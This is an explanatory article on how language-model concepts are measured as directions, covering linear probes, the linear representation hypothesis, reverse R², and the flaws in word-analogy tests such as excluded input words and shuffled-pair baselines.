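# What probing and vector arithmetic prove about how language models represent concepts

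## What it means to say a model represents something as a direction

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens in between, often report that a model represents a concept as a *direction*. The concept might be gender, truth, the location of a city, or whether a film review is favourable. Shifting the numbers one way corresponds to more of the concept, and shifting them the opposite way to less of it. The best-known example is king − man + woman ≈ queen. The evidence usually comes from a simple classifier or from adding and subtracting vectors. The claim that a model represents a concept as a direction can mean at least four different things, and how good the evidence is depends heavily on which one is meant.

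### Activations, probes and directions

A model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a list of *d* numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. The list at a given layer is the *activation*, written h here. It is a vector, a point in *d*-dimensional space. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, *d* is 896; in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct it is 2,048. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing in this running total singles out the individual coordinates. There is therefore no particular reason to expect sentiment to be represented by one coordinate, such as the 412th, when it could lie along any direction in the space.

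To compare two such arrows u and v, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In hundreds of dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors is nearly always close to 0.

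Sentiment makes a good running example, since people have looked for it in many models. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave models template film reviews in which an adjective and a verb were either both positive (incredible, enjoyed) or both negative (horrible, hated). One way to get a direction from such data is the *difference of means*:

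v = (average h over positive reviews) − (average h over negative reviews)

Another is to train a *linear probe*, a classifier that sees only a weighted sum of the activation while the model itself stays frozen:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the threshold b from labelled examples, and w is used as the direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two methods gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.991. A random direction had a cosine similarity of 0.005 with either one.

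Nothing guarantees that a probe's weights and a difference of means will point the same way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of object, though they are stored in the same format. A difference of means is a displacement that can be added to an activation, while probe weights are a rule for reading an activation. If both equal (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space, their cosine is 1. Measuring the first coordinate in units a tenth the size multiplies its values by ten. The displacement becomes (10, 1), but the weights must become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading, so the cosine drops to about 0.2 even though no information has changed. A cosine between a probe and a displacement therefore has meaning only relative to a chosen geometry, which papers rarely state.

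As for scores, accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a probe gets right. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and the number doesn't depend on where anyone puts the cut-off. The two can come apart. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, gave probes only a random seven-dimensional slice of Qwen2.5-0.5B's activations on tweets, and got an accuracy of 53% with an AUROC of 0.74. For numerical properties, such as a city's latitude, the usual score is R²:

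R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the property)

A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that goes negative, with no floor.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who writes "this model represents sentiment as a direction" may mean any of these:

| Claim | Typical measurement | Later tests that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
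| A probe can read sentiment from the activations (it is *decodable*) | Accuracy, AUROC or R² on held-out text | Control tasks, untrained networks, simpler text features, checks for correlated properties |
| Sentiment accounts for much of the representation | Share of the activations' variance that sentiment predicts | How many directions erasure has to remove; concepts that need more than one direction |
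| The model *uses* the direction | Change in output after an edit to the activations | Deleting a direction; adding or swapping one |
| The direction still works on new kinds of input | The same probe or edit on different data, without refitting | Word analogies, consistency of offsets, checks for correlated properties |

Decodability is easy to show. Probes that Khan and colleagues trained on the full activations of two Qwen2.5 models classified 89% to 93% of film-review sentences and tweets correctly, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.98. But in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) cite classical theory that a linear readout can recover almost any reasonably smooth property of an input from enough random nonlinear features of it. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network only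 about 100 units wide.

Their remedy is to run the regression backwards as well. Forward R² measures how well the activation predicts the property. *Reverse R²* measures how well the property predicts the activation:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

where z is the property (or set of properties), ĥ(z) is the best linear prediction of the activation from z, and E is an average over inputs. At a width of 1,024, forward R² was about 1 whether or not the network had any training. Reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network. It was 0.78 for one trained to report the coordinates, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. So a near-perfect probe is compatible with a representation that is mostly about the property and with one that is mostly about something else.

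Real models fall in between. For DINOv3, an image model, Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the positions of objects in drawn scenes with a forward R² of 0.88, while reverse R² was 0.18 (0.02 for the same architecture with random weights). A general-purpose model represents many other things, so a low reverse score doesn't count against it. The way the activations spread out also limits the reverse score. In one of the two drawing styles, the maximum was 0.61, and the model reached about a third of that. For a single property like sentiment, the maximum can be far lower.

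The same gap appears in the Qwen language models, where Khan and colleagues found that one component explained over 99% of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text. They also built eight directions for emotions such as joy and anger, and gave a probe only an activation's position along each. After they removed the dominant component from the directions, the probe still classified 88% of tweets correctly in the smaller model and 90% in the larger, within a point of the original scores. Sentiment is thus easy to read from parts of the activation that contribute almost nothing to its variance on neutral text.

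Experiments that edit the activations can test whether the model *uses* sentiment. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, classified correctly, and deleted the sentiment direction at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a sentiment axis from the newer Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by 37.2 points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88.

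Deleting a random direction is a weak baseline for those large contrasts, because it removes so little of the activation. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Khan and colleagues found that deleting the subspace spanned by their emotion directions removed 4.66% of the activation's squared length, while deleting a random subspace of the same dimension removed 0.77%. When they scaled the emotion edit down to match, it still lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.39 points more than the random edit did (1.10 in the larger model). On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't overturn the larger results, since tiny edits should have small effects, but some of the original gap reflects the size of the edit and not its content.

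The sentiment direction does worst on new kinds of input. Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment component between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4b and counted how often the model's output flipped. Using the difference of means as the direction, it flipped 82% of the time on template reviews but 17% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film-review sentences. The probe's direction gave 86% and 17%, and a direction optimised specifically to change the output gave 100% and 54%. Testing only on templates would have badly overstated the effect of these directions, even though the test was causal.

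### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Findings about single concepts feed a general thesis, the *linear representation hypothesis*. The AI company Anthropic gave it its modern form in 2022: each feature (roughly, each property that the model keeps track of) has its own direction φ, and an activation is a sum of the directions for whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength α:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

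In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that this wording had mixed two ideas, that every feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly, combining by addition and growing stronger by scaling. Olah thinks linear behaviour is much the deeper property, and a two-dimensional feature could still have it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that a layer stores features linearly and that a later layer can read them out linearly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds a sparsity condition, which allows only a limited number of the strengths to be nonzero for any one input.

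For an audit, the most important distinction is how many features the claim covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which models represent "some or many" features as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority that way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and pointed out that more linear examples do little to support the strong form. A search for directions will find the features that have them, so its results don't show how many features are represented in other ways.

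Taken literally, the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are single directions, is false. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several more counterexamples. Counterexamples can't refute the weak form, that some features are single directions. One good example anywhere makes it true, and when a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some". The weak form also doesn't predict which other concepts will be linear. Evidence on the word pair king and queen doesn't settle how a model handles gender bias in a sentence about a nurse, and evidence from one model doesn't settle what its successor will do. The weak form is almost certainly true, but it is nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether a particular model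 has a usable direction for deception.

### Naming the model, layer, feature and data

Lee and colleagues propose to give up on the general question. A claim should name a model M, a location *l* inside it, a feature *f* and a distribution of inputs D, and it should say whether it concerns the *formation* of a representation or its *use*. Their Definition 4 puts formation like this. The feature is linearly represented if there exist weights W and an offset b such that

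E over x from D of [ ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation at location *l* for input x, y(x) is the correct answer, ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions, and ε is the largest average penalty the researcher will accept. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate.

To test whether a model uses a representation, the researcher specifies an edit I and replaces the activation h(x) with I(h(x)). The model uses the representation if this edit changes its output in the same way that changing the concept in the input would. For example, if the edit makes the sentiment component of a glowing review's activation negative, the model should respond as it would to a bad review.

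Whether something counts as linearly represented depends on all four labels: the feature, the location, the data and the tolerance ε. The choice of feature matters because it may not match how the model organises information. Lee and colleagues recall a model trained on the board game Othello, where probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%. Location matters too. The main theoretical arguments for linear structure cover only a model's last layer, yet experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation. The Qwen2.5-3B probes at layer 18 show the effect of the data and the tolerance. With ε set at 7%, sentiment is linearly represented on tweets, where the error is 6.5%, but not on film-review sentences, where it is 8.7%. At ε = 10% it passes on both, so passing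 means very little if the tolerance was chosen after seeing the results.

The definition covers decodability and use but leaves three gaps. W and b may differ for every dataset, so a claim can hold on tweets and on reviews even if no single direction works on both. The definition also doesn't specify how much of the representation the feature must take up, so the wide untrained network from the simulation would pass the formation test. Finally, it doesn't explicitly require the edit I to act along the direction that the probe found. A study could show decodability with one direction and use with another, then report them as the same direction.

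### What rests on the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Of the papers they sorted by role, nearly 40 use the hypothesis to justify a method, 11 offer supporting examples, 6 offer counterexamples and 1 investigates when the hypothesis holds.

Reading a probe's weights as *the* direction for a concept assumes that the concept has one. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs, assumes that this addition means the same thing for every input. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, builds in the additive formula. Monitors that check a model's activations for signs of deception share any flaws in the tools they are built on. Lee and colleagues note that if the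 linear representation hypothesis fails for some model and feature, the measurements made there are still valid as observations. However, there is no longer the same reason to prefer a linear method over a nonlinear one.

Direct tests of the assumption are rare. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into the dictionary entries for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, the right entries were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Either the steering vectors or the autoencoder's dictionary may miss the concepts, and it's hard to tell which.

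## How word-analogy tests overstated their results

The equation king − man + woman ≈ queen comes from *word embeddings*, which are older and simpler than the language models discussed so far. A word embedding is a table that gives every word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways to learn such a table from raw text. One trains a small network to predict a word from the words around it, and the other trains it to predict the surrounding words from the word. The researchers' software, word2vec, made embeddings a standard tool, and the paper's analogy test became the usual way to compare them. Good embeddings score between 60% and 80%. A large part of that score comes from the way the test works, so it is weaker evidence than many researchers thought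 that relations such as "capital of" are fixed directions.

### The test, step by step

A question consists of two pairs of words with the same relation, a : a∗ and b : b∗, with the last word hidden. Take France : Paris and Italy : Rome. The *offset* of a pair is the difference between its two vectors, here Paris − France. If the relation is a direction, different pairs should have nearly the same offset:

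a∗ − a ≈ b∗ − b

Adding b to both sides gives a way to find the missing word, because a∗ − a + b should land close to b∗. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the target x = a∗ − a + b.
2. Measure the cosine between x and the vector of every word in the vocabulary.
3. Strike a, a∗ and b from the list of candidates.
4. Return the remaining word with the highest cosine, and count it as correct only if it is exactly b∗.

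The third step is easy to miss because Mikolov and colleagues mention it once, in parentheses, and the usual formula for the method leaves it out.

Their test, now known as the Google set, has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Five categories are semantic (such as capitals, currencies, and US cities and their states) and nine are grammatical (such as plurals, comparatives and past tenses). The team listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions, so 68 American cities produced about 2,500 questions. A random guess from such a large vocabulary is almost never right. Older embeddings from other groups scored between 2% and 12%, and the best of the new ones reached 65.6%. The test clearly measures a real difference between embeddings, but it's less clear that the difference has to do with consistent offsets.

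### Letting the input words compete

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test on word2vec embeddings without excluding the input words from the possible answers. In an analogy such as debug : debugging :: scream : ?, a∗ is debugging and b is scream. The nearest word to the target was b in 93% of cases and a∗ in another 5%. All other words, including the right answer, made up the remaining 2%.

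This happens because the offset is usually short, so adding it to b gives a target that is still closest to b itself. Once the test excludes b, the closest remaining word is one of b's near neighbours, and b∗ is often among them.

Two other studies measured the drop on the Google set. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, used GloVe, Stanford's alternative to word2vec. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, used the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles.

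| Embedding | Accuracy with input words excluded | Accuracy with input words allowed | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec, 300 dimensions | 74% | 21% | Nissim and colleagues |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 72% | 19% | Schluter |
| GloVe, 100 dimensions | 63% | 33% | Schluter |
| GloVe, 50 dimensions | 46% | 30% | Schluter |

When the GloVe vectors returned an input word, it was b 99% of the time. Excluding the input words also changes which of the three GloVe embeddings looks best. The 300-dimensional vectors score highest by a wide margin with the exclusion but come last without it. Scores also depend on another common and rarely discussed step, rescaling every vector to length 1 before the test. When Schluter skipped the rescaling but kept the exclusion, the 50-dimensional vectors' score fell from 46% to 21%.

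A variant of the method is less fragile. It multiplies the cosines with a∗ and b and divides by the cosine with a, instead of adding and subtracting vectors. In Nissim and colleagues' runs, its accuracy still fell sharply, from 75% to 47%, when the input words were no longer excluded as answers, a step that isn't part of the formula.

This hidden restriction on the answers can also affect tests of things other than word embeddings. If a researcher edits a language model's activations and checks only which of two chosen words became more probable, the edit can look successful even if the model would have produced a third word.

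### A worked example in two dimensions

With the exclusion in place, the test can record a success even when the two offsets point in nearly opposite directions. Take these four words:

a = (0, 1), a∗ = (0.1, 0.9), b = (1, 0), b∗ = (0.9, 0.4)

Add one unrelated word, c = (0.5, 0.8), so that the test has a wrong answer to choose. The offsets are

a∗ − a = (0.1, −0.1)

b∗ − b = (−0.1, 0.4)

Their dot product is −0.01 − 0.04 = −0.05, and their lengths are about 0.141 and 0.412, so the cosine between them is about −0.86. The displacement from b to b∗ therefore doesn't describe how a relates to a∗.

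The target is x = (0.1, −0.1) + (1, 0) = (1.1, −0.1), and its cosines with the five words are:

| Word | Cosine with the target |
| --- | --- |
| b | 0.996 |
| b∗ | 0.873 |
| c | 0.451 |
| a∗ | 0.020 |
| a | −0.091 |

The literal method returns b. After the exclusion only b∗ and c remain, b∗ wins comfortably, and the question counts as solved.

The pair a : a∗ contributed nothing useful. Without the analogy, b∗ is already the closest word to b, with a cosine of 0.91 against 0.53 for c. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it gives the target (0.9, 0.1), which is even closer to b∗, with a cosine of 0.95. A short offset and a b∗ that happens to be near b are enough to produce the right answer.

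### Baselines that ignore the relation

Linzen checked how often this happens in real embeddings. He ran simpler methods on the same questions, keeping the exclusion but throwing away part of the analogy:

- *Only b* returns the nearest neighbour of b and ignores the other pair.
- *Ignore a* returns the word nearest to a∗ + b.
- *Opposite* subtracts the offset, and returns the word nearest to b − (a∗ − a).

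On plurals, simply choosing the nearest neighbour of b, the third word in the analogy, gave the correct answer 70% of the time. The full method did only about 10 points better, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was correct 45% of the time. A high score on plurals mostly reflects how close "bananas" is to "banana", so it is very weak evidence for a plural direction.

Plurals were the extreme case, but the baselines did badly on superlatives (lucky : luckiest), and the full method beat them in every category. In the embedding with the best overall score, the full method averaged 60%, compared with 31% when it ignored a and 24% when it used only b. So about half of the score needs the complete offset. This is evidence that the other pair carries some information about the answer, though much less than the 60% score suggests.

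The baselines also change which embedding looks best. Linzen's three embeddings differed in how many neighbouring words were used as context in training. The one with the narrowest window had the lowest raw score, 53%, but the largest margin over *only b*, at 42 points against 36 and 33. Judged by that margin, it has the best evidence of consistent offsets. Probing studies later had the same problem of good scores with no trivial method for comparison, and control tasks are one way to address it.

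Linzen also ran the questions backwards. If Chicago to Illinois is a fixed displacement, then Illinois to Chicago is the same displacement with its sign changed, so accuracy should stay about the same. It fell by 11 percentage points on average, with larger drops for US cities (from 69% to 17%) and common capitals (from 90% to 53%).

Part of the drop for US cities probably occurs because a state has many cities, so if the expected answer to a reversed question is Stockton, Sacramento is marked wrong. Linzen adds that when many cities map to one state, their offsets can hardly all be equal. Neither explanation applies to capitals, since each country on the list has only one. Across categories, the change in accuracy under reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change in the *only b* baseline, which doesn't use the offset. The method seems to do well in whichever direction the right answer has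 fewer competing words nearby. The same is true in the two-dimensional example, where the reversed target a − a∗ + b∗ = (0.8, 0.5) is closer to the unrelated word c (0.90) than to b (0.85), so the test now fails on the same two pairs.

### Easy questions and uneven averages

If the method mostly searches near b, it should be more accurate when b∗ is close to b. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, grouped GloVe's results by the cosine between b and b∗. Accuracy was 1.3% where the cosine was below 0.1, 17.3% between 0.4 and 0.5, and 85.5% between 0.8 and 0.9. Word2vec showed the same pattern.

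This correlation alone doesn't prove that offsets are irrelevant, because grammatical forms of one word are close together and may also have more regular offsets than other pairs. Rogers and colleagues separated the two factors by keeping b and b∗ fixed at marry and remarry while varying the example pair. They tried ten pairs that all add "re-" to a verb. With apply : reapply, the method found remarry. With tell : retell it returned "betrothed", with acquire : reacquire "fiancée", and with the other seven "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from marry to remarry was the same every time, so the offsets must differ, even for one of the most regular relations in English.

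The Google set contains few questions of the difficult kind. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has about 98,000 questions, built from 40 relations with 50 word pairs each and split evenly between four types of relation. Some questions accept several answers. The same GloVe embedding scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS.

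Rogers and colleagues, using a different set of GloVe vectors, broke the BATS score down by type and also measured it with the input words allowed:

| Type of relation | Example | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | student : students | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece | 26.3% | 10.8% |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 10.2% | 2.1% |
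| Word formation | able : unable | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% |

An overall score hides large differences between categories. Gladkova and colleagues cite earlier results on the Google analogy set in which accuracy in single categories ranged from 10.5% to 99.4%. Two categories about capitals make up 57% of the semantic questions, while the gender category, which includes king and queen, has only 506 of the set's 19,544 questions, or 2.6%. Weighting the categories equally doesn't help much. It moved Nissim and colleagues' word2vec score only from 74% to 71%, and a single average, however weighted, can't support a claim about a particular relation. Someone who wants to know whether gender is a direction needs the gender score, because accuracy on capitals reveals almost nothing about it.

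A low score doesn't show that the information is missing, either. Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that learns from many example pairs. It trains a classifier to recognise the target class, such as words for women, then looks for a word that is both in that class and close to king. This method scored 44.3% on BATS, against 26.1% for the offset method, and allowing the input words as answers barely changed its score (44.7%). The relation was therefore decodable in many cases where the offset from a single pair didn't recover it. Even this method did much better when b and b∗ were close.

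The familiar pictures of parallel arrows from countries to capitals don't prove that the offsets between the vectors are consistent. The pictures come from principal component analysis, which flattens the vectors onto the two directions along which they vary most. Schluter points out that if the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, the flattened picture will tend to place the clusters side by side, and the lines between them will look roughly parallel. Clustering is a much weaker property than a consistent offset. Swapping the vectors for Dane and Frenchman would leave the words for nationalities just as tightly clustered, but the offsets from Danish to Dane and from French to Frenchman would no longer match the others.

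### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

Excluding the input words from the possible answers distorted results most in research on social bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported the analogy in its title from the Google News vectors, along with "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". Versions of the second analogy with "man" and "woman" in place of "father" and "mother" became a standard illustration of sexism in AI.

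Nissim and colleagues reran the queries with and without the usual rule that excludes the input words from the answers. With the rule, man : doctor :: woman gave "gynecologist", he : doctor :: she gave "nurse", and man : computer programmer :: woman gave "homemaker". Without it, the answers were "doctor", "doctor" and "computer programmer". The rule had made the unbiased answers impossible, so their absence couldn't count as evidence of bias.

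However, the new answers don't show that the embedding is fair. The unrestricted method returns b for most questions of any kind, so it would probably return "doctor" whether or not the embedding contains a stereotype.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about the exclusion and discuss it in an appendix. They note that the word closest to the target is often the input word itself, and that ruling it out often produces two opposing analogies, in which x and y can trade places. For most of their analysis they used a different score, which looks for whole pairs of words x and y that match the pair she and he:

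score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

This avoids choosing "doctor" in advance, but a word paired with itself still scores 0. The results also depend on settings that have no obvious correct value. When Nissim and colleagues used this score to complete man : doctor :: woman, they got "nurse" from the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" from the 50,000 that the original study started from, and "gynecologist" from 100,000 or more. "Gynecologist" is word number 51,839, just past the original cut-off. It is arguably not a stereotype, since the relation could be "doctor whose patients are women".

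Researchers also chose which answers to report. In a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their queries backwards and still found examples that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the last version's list, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

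The embeddings can still be biased, and Nissim and colleagues say plainly that they are. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer better evidence of bias in the same paper as their analogies. They measured how far each occupation lies along the direction she − he, and compared this with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the occupation is. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.51, but the measurement excludes no answers and uses no hand-picked query. They also took the offsets of ten gender pairs, such as woman − man and daughter − son, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them, far more than for random vectors. They acknowledge that the individual offsets were still not parallel.

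### Would a person exclude the input words too?

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers is defensible, since nobody completes "France is to Paris as Italy is to…" with "Italy", and traditional definitions of analogy require four different terms. Linzen grants this in a footnote, but replies that while such a rule may well improve a solver's score, it makes the score weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged. That seems right. The rule is sensible in software meant to complete analogies, but in a test of whether a relation is a direction, it produces part of the result that was supposed to come from the geometry.

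The rule also fails whenever the right answer repeats a word from the question. Snow : white :: sugar : white is a valid analogy, but the rule makes it impossible to solve. The same problem affects verbs like "split", whose past tense is also "split".

Defenders of embeddings have a stronger argument available, which is that the unrestricted test is too strict. Write e for the offset a∗ − a and d for b∗ − b, and suppose that b and b∗ have length 1, as they do after the usual rescaling. The target is b + e. It is closer to b∗ than to b when (b + e) · d > 0. For vectors of length 1, b · d equals −‖d‖²/2, so the condition becomes

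cos(e, d) > ‖d‖ / (2‖e‖)

If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must exceed 0.5 for the unrestricted test to return b∗ rather than b. Random directions in 300 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.2. Offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would therefore be much more similar than random ones, but the test would still return b every time.

Neither 74% nor 21% reliably measures how regular the relations are, because the restricted test can pass offsets that are nearly opposite and the unrestricted test can fail offsets that are substantially aligned. It makes more sense to compare the offsets with one another, as *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) does, than to search for a nearest word. By that measure, several popular embeddings do contain regular relations.

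## Measuring whether vector offsets are consistent

To compare offsets such as Paris − France and Rome − Italy directly, researchers need a baseline for how similar they would be if the vectors contained no such relation. Work on word embeddings now has a good baseline, and the measured similarity exceeds it by a wide margin for grammatical relations but only a narrow one for facts and word meanings. The best-known evidence from language models uses a baseline that is easier to exceed, so it supports a weaker conclusion than its wording suggests.

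### Taking the analogy score apart

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar begin *Analogies minus analogy test* with the quantity that the test maximises. With e again for the example offset a∗ − a and d for b∗ − b, and leaving aside the division by vector lengths, the right answer scores

(b + e) · b∗ = b · b∗ + e · b∗

Since b∗ = b + d, the last product splits again:

(b + e) · b∗ = b · b∗ + e · d + e · b

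The product b · b∗ is the *within-pair similarity*, for instance how close Rome is to Italy. The *offset similarity* e · d is the only part that compares the two offsets. The remaining part, e · b, doesn't involve b∗, so for vectors of length 1 it is the same for every candidate answer and can't help choose between them.

In the two-dimensional example where nearly opposite offsets passed the test, within-pair similarity contributes 0.90, offset similarity −0.05 and e · b 0.10, for a total of 0.95. Real embeddings have a less extreme version of this imbalance. In the Google News word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that within-pair similarity was the largest part for the relations in BATS, the broader analogy set. Offset similarity was almost always smaller, though its average was positive for every relation.

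Fournier and colleagues also show that the test returns b, when the rules allow it, because the offsets are not similar enough to each other. The common explanation is that the offsets are short, but in these vectors they are about as long as the word vectors themselves. If two offsets are equally long, their cosine must be above 0.5 for b∗ to rank above b. In the word2vec vectors, the average is 0.295 even for inflections, the most regular type of relation.

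### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

An average cosine of 0.295 is far from 1, but it is also far from the 0 that random directions would give. To judge such numbers, Fournier and colleagues define two scores. The *offset concentration score* is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. With N word pairs, and oᵢ for the offset of pair i rescaled to length 1,

OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

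A high value doesn't by itself show that the vectors encode the relation. As in the two-dimensional plots of countries and capitals, two separate clusters are enough to make the offsets roughly parallel, even if France is paired with Beijing and China with Paris.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Write each country as the average country plus a deviation uᵢ, and its capital as the average capital plus a deviation vᵢ. If D is the difference between the two averages, the offset of pair i is

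D + (vᵢ − uᵢ)

In a high-dimensional space, where unrelated deviations are nearly perpendicular, the cosine between two such offsets is about

‖D‖² / (‖D‖² + ‖v − u‖²)

Let D and all the deviations have length 1. If a capital's deviation is unrelated to its country's, ‖v − u‖² is 2 and the cosine between offsets is 1/3, for both correct and incorrect pairs. Now suppose Paris differs from the average capital somewhat as France differs from the average country, so that matched deviations have a cosine of 0.5. For correct pairs, ‖v − u‖² falls to 1 and the cosine between offsets rises to 1/2, while for incorrect pairs it stays at 1/3. Only this gap between correct and incorrect pairs shows that the vectors carry information about which capital belongs to which country.

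The *pairing consistency score* measures the gap. It keeps the starting words of a relation in place, shuffles the end words so that no true pair survives, and computes the cosines between the new offsets. It then takes the AUROC, which here is the probability that a cosine from the true pairs exceeds one from the shuffled pairs, and averages it over 50 shuffles:

PCS = average over shuffles of AUROC(true cosines, shuffled cosines)

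The chance score is 0.5. Shuffled pairs are the right comparison because they contain the same words as the true pairs, and therefore the same clusters, and differ only in how the words are matched. Pairs of random words would differ in both the words and the matching.

These are the results for word2vec, averaged over the relations of each type:

| Type of relation | Pairing consistency, true pairs | Offset concentration, true pairs | Offset concentration, end words shuffled | Offset concentration, mismatched categories |
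| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | .851 | .295 | .111 | .147 |
| Derivation (word formation) | .679 | .156 | .088 | .120 |
| Encyclopedic (facts) | .559 | .198 | .170 | .260 |
| Lexical (word meaning) | .539 | .031 | .015 | .093 |

For the last column, Fournier and colleagues took the starting words from one relation and the end words from another of the same type, as if pairing countries with animal sounds. These pairs are unrelated, yet for facts their offsets were more concentrated (.260) than those of the true pairs (.198). Mismatched categories may lie further apart, which would make D longer and the offsets more parallel. Entirely random words gave a concentration of .000. The pairing consistency of every artificial set was within .001 of chance.

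The offsets for inflection are consistent in these vectors, but there is only weak evidence that the offsets for facts are. For facts, the cosine between two true offsets is higher than the cosine between two shuffled offsets only 56% of the time, and most of the offset concentration remains when the pairs are wrong. These results are averages over many relations, so a single relation such as "capital of" could be well above or below them.

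Pairing consistency also ranks some relations and embeddings differently from the analogy test. On the analogy test, word2vec does slightly better on facts (20%) than on derivations (16%), but its pairing consistency is much higher for derivations. Of the six embeddings tested, Numberbatch, which also draws on a graph of general knowledge, has the highest pairing consistency on all four types of relation, with .924 for inflections. Yet it solves only 36% of inflection analogies, compared with 69% for word2vec.

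*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) objects that a score's deviation from 0.5 doesn't translate easily into a gain in accuracy. The score is an AUROC, which depends only on how the cosines are ordered, so a small but consistent difference can produce a high score. The score also depends on within-pair similarity. In the simple model, correct pairs score higher than shuffled ones because Paris resembles France more than Beijing does, and Fournier and colleagues found higher pairing consistency for relations whose words are more alike. A high score means that the common displacement takes a word closer to its own partner than to the others, but the two words may also differ in other ways.

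### How word co-occurrence could produce parallel offsets

Nobody trained word2vec to make offsets parallel, so there should be some reason why they partly are. Most explanations start from *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, which measures how much more often a word w appears near a context word c than it would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Subtracting the values for two words cancels p(c):

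PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)]

Suppose "beard" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and four times as common near "man" as near "woman". Its PMI with the first word of each pair is then log 4 higher than with the second. If the ratios match for every context word, subtracting queen's list of PMI values from king's gives the same result as subtracting woman's from man's. Word2vec's vectors are approximately a linear compression of these lists, and a linear map keeps equal differences equal, so the offsets king − queen and man − woman are approximately equal.

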